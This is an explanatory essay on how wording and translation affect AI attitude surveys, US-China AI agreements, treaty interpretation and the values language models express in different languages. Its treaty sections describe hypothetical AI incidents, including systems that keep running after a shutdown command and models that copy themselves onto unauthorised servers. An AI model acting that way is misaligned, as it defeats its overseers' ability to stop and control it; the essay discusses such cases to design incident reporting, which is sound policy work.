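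Answers to questions about trust depend heavily on wording, even within English. In March 2025, 44% of Americans told Pew that they had some or a lot of trust in the United States to regulate AI *effectively*. Stanford HAI reports that in 2025, 31% of Americans trusted their *government* to regulate it *responsibly*. The samples were different, which may account for some of the gap. But "the United States" also includes courts and state legislatures, and many people trust their country more than the people running it.

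"Regulate" is also ambiguous. The survey question doesn't specify the kind of regulation, so respondents who trust a government to regulate AI effectively may expect it to keep dangerous products off the market, to censor what chatbots write, or both.

### Interviews in 70 languages

Surveys can avoid fixed wording by letting people answer in their own words. In December 2025 Anthropic, the American company that develops the language model Claude, invited its users to be interviewed by Claude. *What 81,000 people want from AI* covers interviews with 80,508 people in 159 countries, conducted in 70 languages.

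Claude, the interviewer, asked people what AI would do for them if they could "wave a magic wand", and whether AI had ever taken a step towards that. It then asked if AI could develop in ways contrary to their vision or values. Claude adapted its follow-up questions to their answers. Afterwards, it sorted the transcripts by what people wanted and feared, and rated each person's overall attitude to AI from 1 to 7.

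Worldwide, 67% of interviewees had a positive attitude to AI, and no country fell below 60%. Attitudes were negative in 24% of interviews from sub-Saharan Africa, 26% from Latin America and the Caribbean, 35% from North America and 36% from Western Europe. This matches the usual pattern of more hope in poorer regions, but the range is narrow, and the gap between English speakers and Western Europeans does not appear.

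Everyone in the study already used Claude, which could explain both findings. If English-speaking countries have more people who dislike AI and avoid it, the interviews would have missed them. Anthropic acknowledges that its users had already found AI valuable, and that asking about hopes first may have encouraged people to focus on the positive. The "East Asia" group probably includes few people in mainland China, since Anthropic doesn't offer Claude there.

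The problem of intercepts also remains with open answers, but it arises when a model reads the answers rather than when people give them. A Japanese user who writes that a chatbot's mistakes are "a little inconvenient" may be just as annoyed as an American who calls them a nightmare. A model that takes both literally will rate the Japanese user as more positive. To rule this out, bilingual readers would have to rate a sample of transcripts in each language without seeing Claude's ratings.

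The sorting by topic is probably more reliable, because it's harder to mistake a worry about privacy for one about jobs than to misjudge how strongly somebody feels. Surveillance and privacy came up in 17% of interviews from Western Europe and 7% from East Asia. Among East Asians, 18% feared losing the ability to think for themselves, compared with 16% of interviewees worldwide. People in North America and Oceania were the most likely to worry about a lack of rules and accountability. Unreliable answers were the most common concern overall, at 27%. Existential risk, which here includes uncontrollable AI, was raised by 7% of interviewees.

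Another study by the company shows how much a fixed list can affect answers. In late 2025, Anthropic asked 51,993 Americans to choose their top three hopes for AI from a list of 17, and 48% chose curing disease. In the interviews, only 9% of people mainly wanted AI to solve society's problems, a category that includes disease, poverty and climate change. The most common wish was to do better work. The two groups of people differ, and letting people choose three hopes instead of one raises the share who choose any given hope. Still, someone who would ask for help with emails in an interview could easily choose curing disease from a list.

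### Comparisons that depend less on translation

Comparing groups within one country avoids most translation problems, because everyone answers the same question and any effect of a milder or harsher word for "concerned" (the intercept) cancels out. In Greece, 59% of people aged 50 and over were mainly concerned about AI, compared with 18% of those under 35. In the United States, the corresponding figures were 54% and 47%. Comparing the sizes of these gaps requires equal loadings, but 41 points and 7 points are far enough apart to allow for considerable error in that assumption.

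A survey result applies only to the question asked. Poushter and colleagues found older people more concerned in most countries, whereas Ipsos found that people under 35 were both the most nervous and the most excited age group. A young person with strong feelings both ways would choose "equally concerned and excited" in the first survey, and in the second would agree both that AI makes them nervous and that it excites them.

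Comparing a country's results over time is similarly safe if the wording and sampling stay the same. Between 2025 and 2026, the share of people excited about AI fell by eight percentage points in both Britain and Germany. The comparison between years in each country would still be valid even if the German word for "excited" were a poor match for the English one.

Translation errors are also unlikely to explain a ranking that is the same in every country, because many translators would have had to make mistakes in the same direction. In all 47 countries of the Melbourne study, people had more confidence in the technical ability of AI systems than in their safety, security and effect on society.

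Comparing levels between countries is riskier, but large differences are believable when they appear in surveys with different questions and samples. South Koreans are less worried than Americans by 24 points in the Ipsos survey and 34 points in the Pew survey. The evidence is nearly as good that people in English-speaking countries worry more than people in most of Western Europe, with Italy as the main exception. A gap of five or ten points on a single question deserves little weight, as does the claim that Brazilians are keener on AI than Germans, which is true in the Ipsos survey but not in the Pew survey.

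Pollsters could make such rankings more reliable with a method that Gary King and colleagues published in 2004. King's team asked people in China and Mexico how much say they had in what their government did, and the Chinese respondents reported having more than the Mexican ones. The team also asked people to rate the political influence of several invented characters. When the researchers used these ratings to correct for how each person used the scale, the order reversed.

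A survey on AI could describe a woman who uses a chatbot every day but checks everything it tells her, and ask people how nervous she is. Translators would still have to put the description into each language, but "checks everything it tells her" is much easier to translate into Japanese or Yoruba than "nervous".

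## International agreements on AI written in more than one language

Once governments have announced an agreement, they have a harder time correcting its wording than a pollster has correcting a translated question, especially if each government has announced the agreement in its own words. A pollster who distrusts the translation can reword the question and ask it again.

China's president, Xi Jinping, visited Washington from 23 to 25 September 2026. Afterwards, each government published a list of what he and President Trump had agreed, and both lists included AI. According to the White House, the two presidents had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", or SI, instead of "artificial intelligence". The Chinese list left out that agreement and used "AI" throughout. Xinhua's *China respects U.S. choice on what term to use for artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that a foreign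 ministry spokesperson, when asked about this, said that China respected the American choice of term and that the parties could talk further "to seek consensus" as AI develops. This looks like a polite way of not confirming the American account, since governments that had already agreed on a term wouldn't usually need to seek consensus about it.

### The two September lists

The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the American wording. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) gives the Chinese list in English.

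| Subject | White House | Chinese list |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the dialogue | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Whether it exists yet | the countries "established" it | they "agree on the establishment of" it |
| Topic | "risks and benefits related to SI" | "risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
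| Incidents | a communication channel for "SI incidents" | a communication channel for "AI incidents" |
| What to call the technology | "super intelligence" | no entry |
| Iran | can never have a nuclear weapon | should honour its commitment not to develop one |
| International waterways | no country or institution may impose tolls | the same |

Apart from the name of the technology, the passages on AI are almost identical, and even share the slightly odd phrase "the next exchange will occur". Officials presumably agreed on one text, and each government then inserted its own term. The two versions differ more on Iran, and translation doesn't explain the difference. The American version rules out an Iranian bomb under any circumstances, while the Chinese version holds Iran to a promise it has already made.

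Translators did cause some differences, though. Three hours before the list in the table appeared, Xinhua published another English account, *China, U.S. reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026). It used "trade council" and "transit fees", which became "Board of Trade" and "tolls" in the later version. The White House also uses the later terms, so somebody probably revised the English to match the American text. The revision did not change "AI", which suggests that China kept that word on purpose.

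The US and Chinese governments can add a word to both texts when both want it. After the presidents met in Beijing in May, the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) described a relationship based on "fairness and reciprocity". In September, both governments' lists included "respect, fairness, and reciprocity".

### A new name for the same systems

Four days after the White House published its list, Trump signed an order telling federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence". According to Giella's *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (2026), the order defines the term as whatever American law already calls artificial intelligence. That includes any machine-based system, even a spam filter, that pursues objectives set by people and makes predictions, recommendations or decisions that influence its surroundings. The new name therefore refers to the same systems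 as the old one but has a very different connotation. Trump wanted that change because, he had complained, "artificial" makes the intelligence sound "fake".

People in the AI industry usually write "superintelligence" as one word and use it to mean a hypothetical intellect that surpasses the best human minds. The order's definition also covers spam filters, and having both meanings in use makes American politics harder to follow. In early December, Senator Bernie Sanders called on Congress to ban superintelligence, surely without meaning to include spam filters. Representative Ted Lieu said Congress would keep "SI" for models close to the industry's meaning, and California's governor told state agencies to go on writing "artificial intelligence". The State Department's page on its "flagship effort on Super Intelligence" still uses "AI" four times.

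The American definition may also change. According to *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026), the order gave Trump's science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition. So if the presidents did agree on the term in September, they did so before the American government had legally defined it.

China had a reason to avoid the term besides national pride. The obvious Chinese equivalent is 超级智能, which is also the Chinese title of Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. Chinese readers would probably have thought a dialogue about 超级智能 concerned machines far smarter than people, and might have wondered whether such machines already existed. Officials kept the scope of the dialogue close to the American definition by writing 人工智能 ("artificial intelligence") instead.

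### "Joint guardrails" and "human control" in Shenzhen

The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but didn't describe any. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) uses "minimum" instead of "joint" and adds that the two discussed superintelligence without defining it. "Joint" indicates who would have the guardrails and "minimum" suggests how demanding they would be, but neither word specifies what they are supposed to prevent.

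Xi urged the United States and China to address AI's security risks and keep the technology under human control, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The article's headline uses "safety" where its summary uses "security", and both words are *anquan* in Chinese. In September, Xi had already said that AI's development should be "always under human control", according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026).

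Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, also used the word "control", but for something he opposes. He wrote in September that the United States rejects "a globalist scheme of control" over AI, as Stan (2026) reports in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*. Xi was talking about people controlling machines, while Kratsios was talking about international bodies controlling what countries do with them, and someone could easily want the first without the second. The two governments do disagree about international regulation, which Trump rejected again in Shenzhen, but that is a difference of opinion rather than a misunderstanding.

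The most specific claim about the November meeting came a day later from the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. Faisal (2026), in *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI*, quotes him as telling CNBC that humans should "always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". He added that SI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions".

The two halves of this statement set different rules. The first covers every military decision but requires only that a human be involved, perhaps only by switching the system on. The second forbids autonomy, but only for major actions. If a drone on patrol shoots down another drone without human approval, it may break the first rule but comply with the second.

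Bessent's use of "SI" makes the scope even less clear. Under the order's definition, his statement arguably covers the automatic guns that warships have used against incoming missiles since the 1980s, because the guns fire faster than a person could decide to. It may not cover any weapon in service under the industry's definition.

Journalists then changed the statement further, still in English. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) kept the idea of involvement but replaced "SI" with "artificial intelligence". Faisal's headline has humans staying "in control". Udinmwen (2026) puts them "in charge" in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* and notes that neither side has explained how the agreement will work. A Chinese editor could translate each headline accurately and would still produce three quite different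 versions.

Bessent announced the military agreement in a television interview. In November 2024, Xi and President Biden had agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments put this in their written accounts. That agreement covered a single decision, which each government already knew how to recognise.

### The legal rule for texts in several languages

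None of these documents is a treaty. If the presidents had signed one in English and Chinese, lawyers would have turned to Article 33 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969). China is a party to the convention. The United States has never ratified it but treats much of it as customary law. Under Article 33, an interpreter proceeds roughly as follows:

1. Give equal authority to the text in each language in which the parties authenticated the treaty, unless they agreed that one text prevails.
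2. Ignore translations into other languages, unless the parties agreed that these count too.
3. Presume that the terms have the same meaning in every authentic text.
4. If the texts still seem to differ after the usual methods of interpretation, such as looking at context and drafting history, choose the meaning that best reconciles them in light of the treaty's object and purpose.

The International Court of Justice had to do this in the LaGrand case, decided in 2001. Two German brothers, Karl and Walter LaGrand, had killed a man during a bank robbery in Arizona, and the authorities didn't tell them in time that they could ask the German consulate for help. Germany sued. On 3 March 1999, the court ordered the United States to do everything it could to stop Walter LaGrand's execution until it had decided the case, but Arizona executed him that same day.

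The judges later had to decide whether the order had been binding. The English text of the court's statute allows the court to indicate measures that "ought to be taken", and the American lawyers argued that "ought" is weaker than "must". The French text has *doivent être prises*, "must be taken", and neither text prevails over the other. The judges therefore considered the statute's purpose, which is to let the court settle disputes with binding decisions. The court could hardly do that if one party were allowed to destroy the subject of the dispute before the judges ruled, so they concluded that the order was binding.

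The judges gave a clear answer, but two years after the execution. A dispute over an AI treaty might never reach a judge, since China and the United States both avoid giving the court general authority over them. They could instead agree beforehand on which language's text prevails. Many of China's investment treaties give priority to the English text. This settles disputes, but it makes one side's lawyers work in a foreign language.

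The European Union has the same problem on a much larger scale because its laws are equally authentic in all 24 official languages. Officials usually draft a law in one language, most often English, and translators produce the other versions. Lawyer-linguists, trained in both law and translation, compare the versions before the law is adopted. If they miss a discrepancy, the EU's Court of Justice interprets the law by comparing the versions and considering the law's purpose.

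In an early example from 1969, the European Commission let member states sell surplus butter at a discount to people on welfare. The German text required a coupon bearing the buyer's name, and Erich Stauder, a resident of Ulm, objected that he shouldn't have to reveal to a shopkeeper that he was poor. The French text required only an "individualised" coupon, which could carry a number instead. The court chose the less intrusive reading for every country.

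The EU's Court of Justice has also held that a term in EU law can have its own meaning, which need not match its meaning in any member state's law. This helps French and German judges read the term the same way, because both can set aside its meaning in their national law. But it depends on a court that every member state obeys. The United States and China could employ lawyer-linguists to check that the English and Chinese texts of an AI agreement match, but they have no such court to rule on what its terms mean.

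### How experts wrote the parallel glossaries

Courts deal with differences in wording after the parties have signed. The parallel glossaries from Brookings and Tsinghua CISS are meant to find them earlier. They come from a Track II dialogue that began in 2019, in which American and Chinese experts discuss AI and national security without representing their governments. The first definitions appeared in 2024. In Munich in February 2025, the experts moved on to terms for risk, and later that year to loss of control. The work continued in stages until January 2026.

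Having each side write its own definitions has advantages over negotiating a single one. Two teams that have to agree on one definition will bargain over it and can easily settle on a phrase vague enough to suit both, which would hide the difference they were looking for. Separate definitions don't require either side to concede anything, so the experts don't need a ministry's permission to publish them. Each side can also start from its own language, as the Chinese experts did with *shikong*, their word for loss of control.

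A negotiator who has read the entries on loss of control in both glossaries knows to ask whether a promise to prevent it covers a system that misbehaves while its operators are watching. Without the glossaries, negotiators might not raise the question until such a system existed.

A glossary written by unofficial experts doesn't bind anyone. Bessent can say "involved" on television regardless of what Brookings wrote about human control, and a Chinese ministry may use a word more loosely than a Tsinghua professor does. Most American readers also depend on the English version of the Chinese entries, which has its own translation problems. Usage can change faster than experts can meet. A definition from 2024 would not have prepared a Chinese diplomat for an American official who uses "super intelligence" to mean any AI system. Glossaries also can't resolve disagreements when the two sides understand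 each other but want different things.

### Whether the nuclear glossaries helped

Experts on nuclear weapons had tried something similar twice.

| Glossary | Who compiled it | What it gives for each term | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| US-China nuclear glossary, 2008 | scientists from both countries | an equivalent in the other language, for about 1,000 terms | equivalents that people use differently |
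| Five-power nuclear glossary, 2015 | the American, British, Chinese, French and Russian governments, led by China | one agreed definition, for 227 terms | terms too contentious to define together |
| US-China AI glossaries, from 2024 | unofficial experts | a separate definition from each side | which definition a government would accept |

A term and its standard translation can differ in meaning. The standard Chinese translation of "deterrence" is *weishe* (威慑). English-speaking strategists usually distinguish deterrence, using threats to stop somebody from acting, from compellence, using threats to make them act. Chinese military writers often use *weishe* for both. If an American general says his missiles are only for deterrence, and the interpreter correctly says *weishe*, a Chinese general may hear an admission that the missiles are partly for coercion.

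There is little evidence that either nuclear glossary changed what governments did. The glossaries probably saved interpreters time and spared experts some confusion, but nobody can say how the talks would have gone without them. Larger events don't suggest much of an effect, and in two recent setbacks terminology was not the obstacle. American and Chinese officials held arms control talks in November 2023, but China suspended them the following July in protest at American arms sales to Taiwan. The five powers jointly declared in January 2022 that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought", and seven weeks later Russia invaded Ukraine and began hinting at nuclear use.

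### How far a deal depends on shared definitions

Many people who work on AI governance think countries need a common vocabulary before they can cooperate. The best support for this comes from agreements in which each side has to check what the other is doing.

In 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to convert launchers for "light" long-range missiles into launchers for "heavy" ones, but they couldn't agree on where to draw the line between the two. The United States announced that it would consider a missile heavy if it was significantly larger than the biggest existing light one. The Soviet Union never accepted this definition, and soon deployed the SS-19, which was much larger than the missile it replaced. Many Americans called this cheating. The Soviet Union had violated only the American definition, but the suspicion did lasting damage to support for arms control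 in Washington. In their next treaty, in 1979, the two sides counted a missile as heavy if it was heavier than the SS-19, a standard they could both measure.

However, rivals have often signed agreements *because* the wording was vague. When the United States and China opened full diplomatic relations in 1979, the United States "acknowledged" the Chinese position that Taiwan is part of China in the English text of their communiqué. The Chinese text used *chengren* (承认), which usually means "recognise" or "admit". The Chinese text of their 1972 communiqué had used a milder phrase, closer to "is aware of". American officials told the Senate that they regarded the English text as binding. The governments have argued about Taiwan ever since, but there would probably have been no communiqué if they had insisted on first settling what each thought of its status.

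Something similar happened in 2001, after an American spy plane collided with a Chinese fighter and landed on Hainan. The American ambassador wrote that his country was "very sorry" for the Chinese pilot's death and for the landing. China's translation used a phrase that suggests a formal apology, while American officials said they hadn't apologised. China released the 24 crew members, and each government could tell its public that it had not backed down.

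Vagueness was useful in these two cases because neither side had to count or inspect anything afterwards. Under the 1972 agreement, however, each government was watching the other's missile silos and had to decide whether what it saw was allowed. So whether an agreement needs shared definitions seems to depend mainly on what it requires the parties to do.

Clear definitions don't guarantee cooperation. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, included a long list of agreed definitions in English and Russian. The two countries exchanged more than 25,000 notifications under it, about matters such as moving a missile from one base to another. Russia suspended its participation in 2023 because of the war in Ukraine, not because of a dispute over definitions.

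The September agreement on AI promises an exchange of views on risks and benefits, which can work without shared definitions, and a channel for incidents, which may need them. Diplomats can exchange views even if one calls the technology SI and the other calls it AI, and they could start by discussing what they mean. As for the channel, Stan points out that the White House didn't say what would count as an incident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, adds that it isn't clear what each side would have to tell the other. Before the summit, the American side had proposed alerts for incidents that amount to national security threats, which is narrower than "incidents" but still leaves each government to decide what threatens it. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) has "safety" in the headline, a word that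 neither government used for the channel.

This may not matter as long as using the channel is optional. The Washington-Moscow hotline of 1963 was meant for emergencies, with no precise definition of an emergency. It worked well enough in the Middle East war of 1967 because each leader could decide whether to send a message. Problems would start if reporting through the channel became mandatory. The word "incident" would then cause more of them than "super intelligence", even though the two lists differ on "super intelligence" and agree on "incident".

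### One notification duty, two readings

A hypothetical treaty requires the United States and China to notify each other within 24 hours of any "loss of control" over an advanced AI system. The Chinese text uses 失控 (*shikong*), and both texts are equally authentic. American officials follow the Brookings glossary, which defines the term as people's inability to direct or oversee a system. Chinese officials follow the Tsinghua entry, which also covers systems that depart from their intended goals. In the first year, identical events occur in both countries.

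| Event | Number in each country | American officials report it | Chinese officials report it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A system departs from its goals, and the staff watching it stop it | 40 | no | yes |
| For some hours, nobody can oversee or stop a system | 3 | yes | yes |
| A criminal gets weapons information from a system that is working normally | 7 | no | perhaps |

The Americans send three notices and receive at least 43 from China. Officials in Beijing conclude that the Americans are hiding about forty incidents. Officials in Washington conclude that Chinese developers are careless, or that China is sending so many notices to see how the United States responds. Each country has kept its promise as it understands it, and inspectors couldn't resolve the dispute because they wouldn't know which events to count.

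The next notice from Beijing arrives in Washington at two in the morning and concerns a system that has copied itself onto servers in both countries. The duty officer has seen 43 of these notices, nearly all about systems that somebody had already switched off, and leaves this one for the day shift.

A lawyer could apply Article 33 and ask which reading better suits the treaty's purpose. If that purpose is to warn of dangers that might cross a border, the American reading looks better for most of the forty events, and the Chinese reading may be better for the weapons information. But this would take months, and the two governments might describe the purpose differently.

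Chalmers's method of dropping the disputed word would be quicker. Negotiators could ask each side whether it wants reports of systems that misbehaved under supervision but caused no harm. If both say no, they disagreed only about a word and can exclude such cases in a sentence. If China wants the reports and the United States refuses because they would expose companies' secrets, the disagreement is real and they will have to bargain over it.

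### Writing a trigger both sides can apply

Negotiators can avoid much of this by defining the duty to notify in terms of observable events. Instead of requiring notice of a "loss of control", the treaty could require it when a system runs on a computer its operator hasn't authorised, is still running ten minutes after a shutdown command, or enters a network in the other country without permission. These conditions are all easier to translate than "control", and engineers could check most of them in a computer's records.

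Arms control has good precedents. In 1988, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to give each other at least 24 hours' notice of every long-range missile launch from land or submarine, including the planned date, launch area and impact area, so neither had to decide whether a launch was threatening. Under New START, each deployed heavy bomber counted as carrying one warhead, however many it could really carry. The rule didn't describe bombers accurately, but it gave both sides the same total.

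People can work around such rules. An operator who never sends a shutdown command will never have to report that one failed. A list written in 2026 will also miss some of the incidents of 2028. The convention on notifying nuclear accidents, which governments adopted a few months after the Chernobyl disaster of 1986, instead requires a country to report a release of radioactive material that could cross a border and be of "radiological safety significance" to another state. It doesn't say how much radiation that is. This covers accidents nobody foresaw, but it lets the reporting country, which has the most to hide, decide what is significant. An AI treaty could combine a list of events with a general clause for serious cases outside it, and have both sides revise the list every year. The general clause would still be open to different readings, but fewer cases would depend on it.

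Drafting in both languages at once should catch some differences that a translator would miss or feel unable to correct. Canada has written its federal laws this way since 1978, with one drafter working in English and another in French. If something can't be expressed naturally in French, the drafters can change the English too. A Chinese drafter working on the notification duty could point out, while the English is still easy to change, that *shikong* includes the forty supervised failures. The method is slow and needs two skilled drafters. It also won't help when governments have chosen an ambiguous word on purpose, because they may not want the ambiguity pointed out.

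Negotiators can easily test any of these texts on invented cases. Each side could give its duty officers the same thirty short descriptions of incidents, written without the treaty's own terms, and ask them to decide separately which to report. If the two sides disagree about six, the negotiators know which sentences to rewrite. The manual for the international scale of nuclear accidents includes worked examples to help countries rate events consistently. Agreement on invented cases can't show that a government will report a real incident that embarrasses it, but it would make it harder for that government to blame a failure to report on a misunderstanding.

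The hospital in Chengdu whose scheduling model copied itself and ran unmonitored for a weekend would make a good first case. Because the hospital was Chinese and the developer American, the officers would have to work out whose incident it was before deciding whether to report it.

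## The values language models express in different languages

Suppose the woman in Durban who inherited her grandmother's house asks a language model whether to sell it, giving it the same facts in English and in Zulu. In English, the model might suggest getting a second valuation and explaining her plans to her cousins, while in Zulu it might praise her loyalty to the family and suggest keeping the house. The two answers would give different weight to her ambition and her promise.

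Researchers use the term "expressed value" for a value that a reader or classifier finds in a model's answers. *Values in the Wild*, a 2025 study by Huang, Durmus and colleagues, catalogued 3,307 expressed values. It defines them by patterns in what a model writes, which leaves open whether the model holds any values of its own.

### Why one model might answer differently

Language models learn from far more English text than Zulu text. Anthropic's *Claude’s values across models and languages* suggests that post-training for consistent values may also work better in languages with plenty of data.

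The kind of text could matter as much as the amount. If a model learned its Zulu largely from Bible translations and government leaflets, and its English partly from property websites, it might associate Zulu questions about houses with duty and English ones with prices. In *One Model, Many Morals*, Farid, Lin and colleagues (2025) found that the sources differ between languages. They searched the public training data of the model OLMo-2-32B for phrases that matched its answers to moral dilemmas. One large collection of web pages supplied 72–78% of the matching documents for answers in Arabic, Hindi and Spanish, but only 18% for Russian. However, a matching phrase doesn't show that a document shaped the answer, and only about 3% of the wording in the English answers matched.

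Speakers of different languages also expect different manners. If Zulu speakers would find it cold to discuss valuations before mentioning the grandmother's death, a model that has learned to write good Zulu will mention the death first.

When a model expresses different values in two languages, the difference can come from the researchers' translation. If they translate "promise" with a Zulu word closer to "oath", the model gets a more serious question in Zulu than in English.

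### Four axes from 309,815 conversations

In July 2026, Anthropic published a study of how the values Claude expresses vary in real use. It covered 309,815 conversations in which people gave Claude a subjective task, such as advising them on a new job. The conversations took place over two weeks in May, according to The Decoder's *Claude responds with more warmth in Hindi and more rigor in Russian*. The sample drew equally on three models (Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7) and the 20 most common languages on Claude's website, with roughly 5,000 conversations for each pairing of model and language.

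The researchers grouped the 3,307 values from the earlier study into 339 broader ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then read each conversation and marked which of the 339 appeared in the answers. It also recorded the task, the topic and the values the user expressed, so the researchers could adjust for all three. Without the adjustment, Claude might seem warmer in Hindi just because more Hindi speakers asked about their families.

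The researchers then looked for values that tend to occur together. Answers that count as "encouraging" often count as "positive" too, and less often as "rigorous", so a single axis from warmth to rigour can summarise all three. The researchers kept the four axes that captured the most variation.

| Axis | What the two ends look like | Languages nearest each end |
|---|---|---|
| Deference to caution | going along with what the user wants; guarding against harm | Arabic; English |
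| Warmth to rigour | encouragement and humour; accuracy and precision | Hindi and Arabic; English and Russian |
| Depth to brevity | explaining fully; doing only what the user asked | English; Arabic |
| Candour to execution | admitting errors and doubts; a polished, confident result | Dutch; Indonesian |

The values Claude expressed varied most between languages in warmth and rigour, and in candour and execution. In Hindi and Arabic, Claude was more polite, used more humour and affirmed people's ideas more often. In English and Russian, it more often challenged assumptions, corrected details and asked for evidence. Anthropic gives the example of two people who ask for feedback on the same business plan, one in Hindi and one in Russian, and come away with different impressions of its quality.

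The four axes account for 15% of the variation between conversations that remains after the adjustments. By comparison, if all 339 values varied independently and equally, any four of them would account for just over 1%. The axes still leave out most of the ways in which Claude's answers differ. Conversations in the same language also vary along these axes, so the 15% is not the share of variation explained by language.

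Differences in averages can be hard to notice in a single conversation. For example, Opus 4.7 averaged 0.24 standard deviations towards caution on the axis from deference to caution, while Sonnet 4.6 averaged 0.14 towards deference. If the scores follow bell curves, a random Opus 4.7 conversation would be more cautious than a random Sonnet 4.6 one about 61% of the time, compared with 50% if the models didn't differ.

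The ends of an axis aren't always opposites. More warmth tended to come with less rigour, and more deference with less caution, but The Decoder notes that depth and brevity could appear in the same conversation, as could candour and execution.

### What Claude's labels can't settle

Hindi speakers often add *ji* to a name, or to the word for "yes", as a mark of respect, and English has no everyday equivalent. If Claude labels *ji* as warmth, Hindi answers will score as warmer than English ones even if Hindi speakers find them only polite. Pollsters have the same problem with intercepts, the baseline scores on a question, which can differ between groups that hold the same underlying attitude.

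According to The Decoder, the company reviewed labels by hand and tested the method on 800 conversations translated into eight languages, but could not rule out remaining bias. The translation test is also hard to interpret, because a good translator will add the honorific *ji* in Hindi. If the Hindi version scores as warmer, the labels may be biased or the Hindi may really be warmer.

In the 2025 study by Huang and colleagues, human reviewers confirmed 98.8% of the value labels. This suggests that gross errors were rare, but agreeing with a suggested label is easier than choosing one. Claude was also labelling its own answers and those of closely related models, so it may share their idea of what counts as warm. To learn whether Hindi speakers come away more encouraged than Russian speakers, researchers would have to ask them, which Anthropic lists as future work.

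The conversations also came from different people. A student writing in Hindi and an engineer writing in Russian may ask about the same topic and express the same values, but in different tones that lead the model to reply differently. Adjusting for task, topic and values doesn't remove the effect of tone.

### The same dilemma in several languages

Researchers can hold the user constant by giving a model the same dilemma in each language. In *Same Values, Different Languages?*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested twelve "Chinese Social Values" this way, which are the official core socialist values under another name. They took topics from the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, and had a language model write dilemmas in Chinese. Each dilemma offers one action that upholds a value and another that sacrifices it for short-term or personal gain. Two annotators checked the dilemmas,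 leaving 14,400. Translations into English, Japanese, Russian, Arabic and Spanish brought the total to 86,400.

They used a smaller test set from this collection to ask four fairly small models how strongly each agreed with the action that upholds the value. Higher numbers in the table mean stronger agreement.

| | Chinese | English | Japanese | Russian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 89.0 | 93.7 | 90.2 | 89.6 |
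| Qwen2.5-32B | 89.0 | 89.0 | 91.8 | 87.3 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 87.5 | 88.5 | 87.0 | 81.7 |
| Mistral-7B | 63.6 | 88.1 | 79.6 | 91.4 |

Mistral-7B scored 28 points higher in Russian than in Chinese, while the two Qwen models, from the Chinese company Alibaba, varied by less than five points. Mistral-7B was trained mainly on English text, so it may have processed some of the Chinese incorrectly, but that wouldn't explain why its answers showed the strongest agreement in Russian.

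The result also depends on how the researchers ask. When Qwen3-8B had to choose between the two actions, the differences in the first row of the table almost disappeared, and its average probability of choosing the action that upholds the value was 62% or 63% in all four languages. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) likewise found that the wording of the prompt moderately affected models' reports of their own values but hardly affected their decisions in concrete situations.

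A high score is weak evidence of sympathy for distinctively Chinese values, because the alternative is always slightly unethical. Someone who has never heard of the core socialist values would probably also choose honesty over a quick profit.

These dilemmas were Chinese in origin, and the other five versions are translations. As a check on this problem, Farid and colleagues included a dataset of moral judgments that researchers collected separately from speakers of Arabic, Chinese, English, Hindi, Russian and Spanish. They compared the answers of 13 models in each language with the majority view among its speakers, using F1, a measure of accuracy on which 1 is perfect. The models scored 0.75 in English, 0.63 in Spanish, 0.62 in Chinese, 0.57 in Russian, 0.47 in Arabic and 0.32 in Hindi.

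Neither bad translation nor treating English speakers' judgments as correct for everyone can explain this ranking. The models did slightly better in English than in Chinese even on a separate set of dilemmas that Chinese annotators had judged.

If half the correct answers are yes and half are no, a model that always gives the same answer scores about 0.33. The score of 0.32 in Hindi could therefore mean that many models were failing at the task, for instance by misreading the dilemmas, so it isn't enough to conclude that they apply a foreign morality in that language.

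The reasons models gave varied less than their verdicts. Farid and colleagues used another model to classify the explanations given by Qwen3.5-27B, the model with the best average score. Weighing consequences was the most common approach in five languages, and duty was the most common in Hindi. An expert who checked 40 explanations in English and Hindi largely agreed with the classifications.

### Limits on human rights

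*When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (Samway, Takagi and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models on 144 scenarios, each presented in eight languages, for a total of 1,152. In each scenario, a government restricts a right, such as freedom of movement or the right to education, in exchange for something else, such as public safety. The models responded in their own words, and GPT-4.1 rated each response from 1 (strongly rejects the restriction) to 5 (strongly endorses it).

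Most models endorsed restrictions more in Chinese and Hindi than in English or Spanish. GPT-3.5's scores varied the most, from 2.82 in Spanish to 4.6 in Hindi. In Zulu, scores ranged from 1.74 for a Claude model to 4.30 for Qwen 2.5, so a Zulu speaker's choice of model could matter more than the choice between Zulu and English.

An instruction could change the models' answers more than the language did. Samway and colleagues told the models to defend either individual rights or government authority. In English, the average score differed between the two instructions by 3.10 points out of a possible 4. No model's score differed nearly that much between languages.

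The format of the answers also mattered. Four people rated a sample of 20 scenarios. No model differed significantly from the raters when giving only a number, but nine of the eleven did when writing a paragraph, and most of those nine endorsed restrictions more than the raters had.

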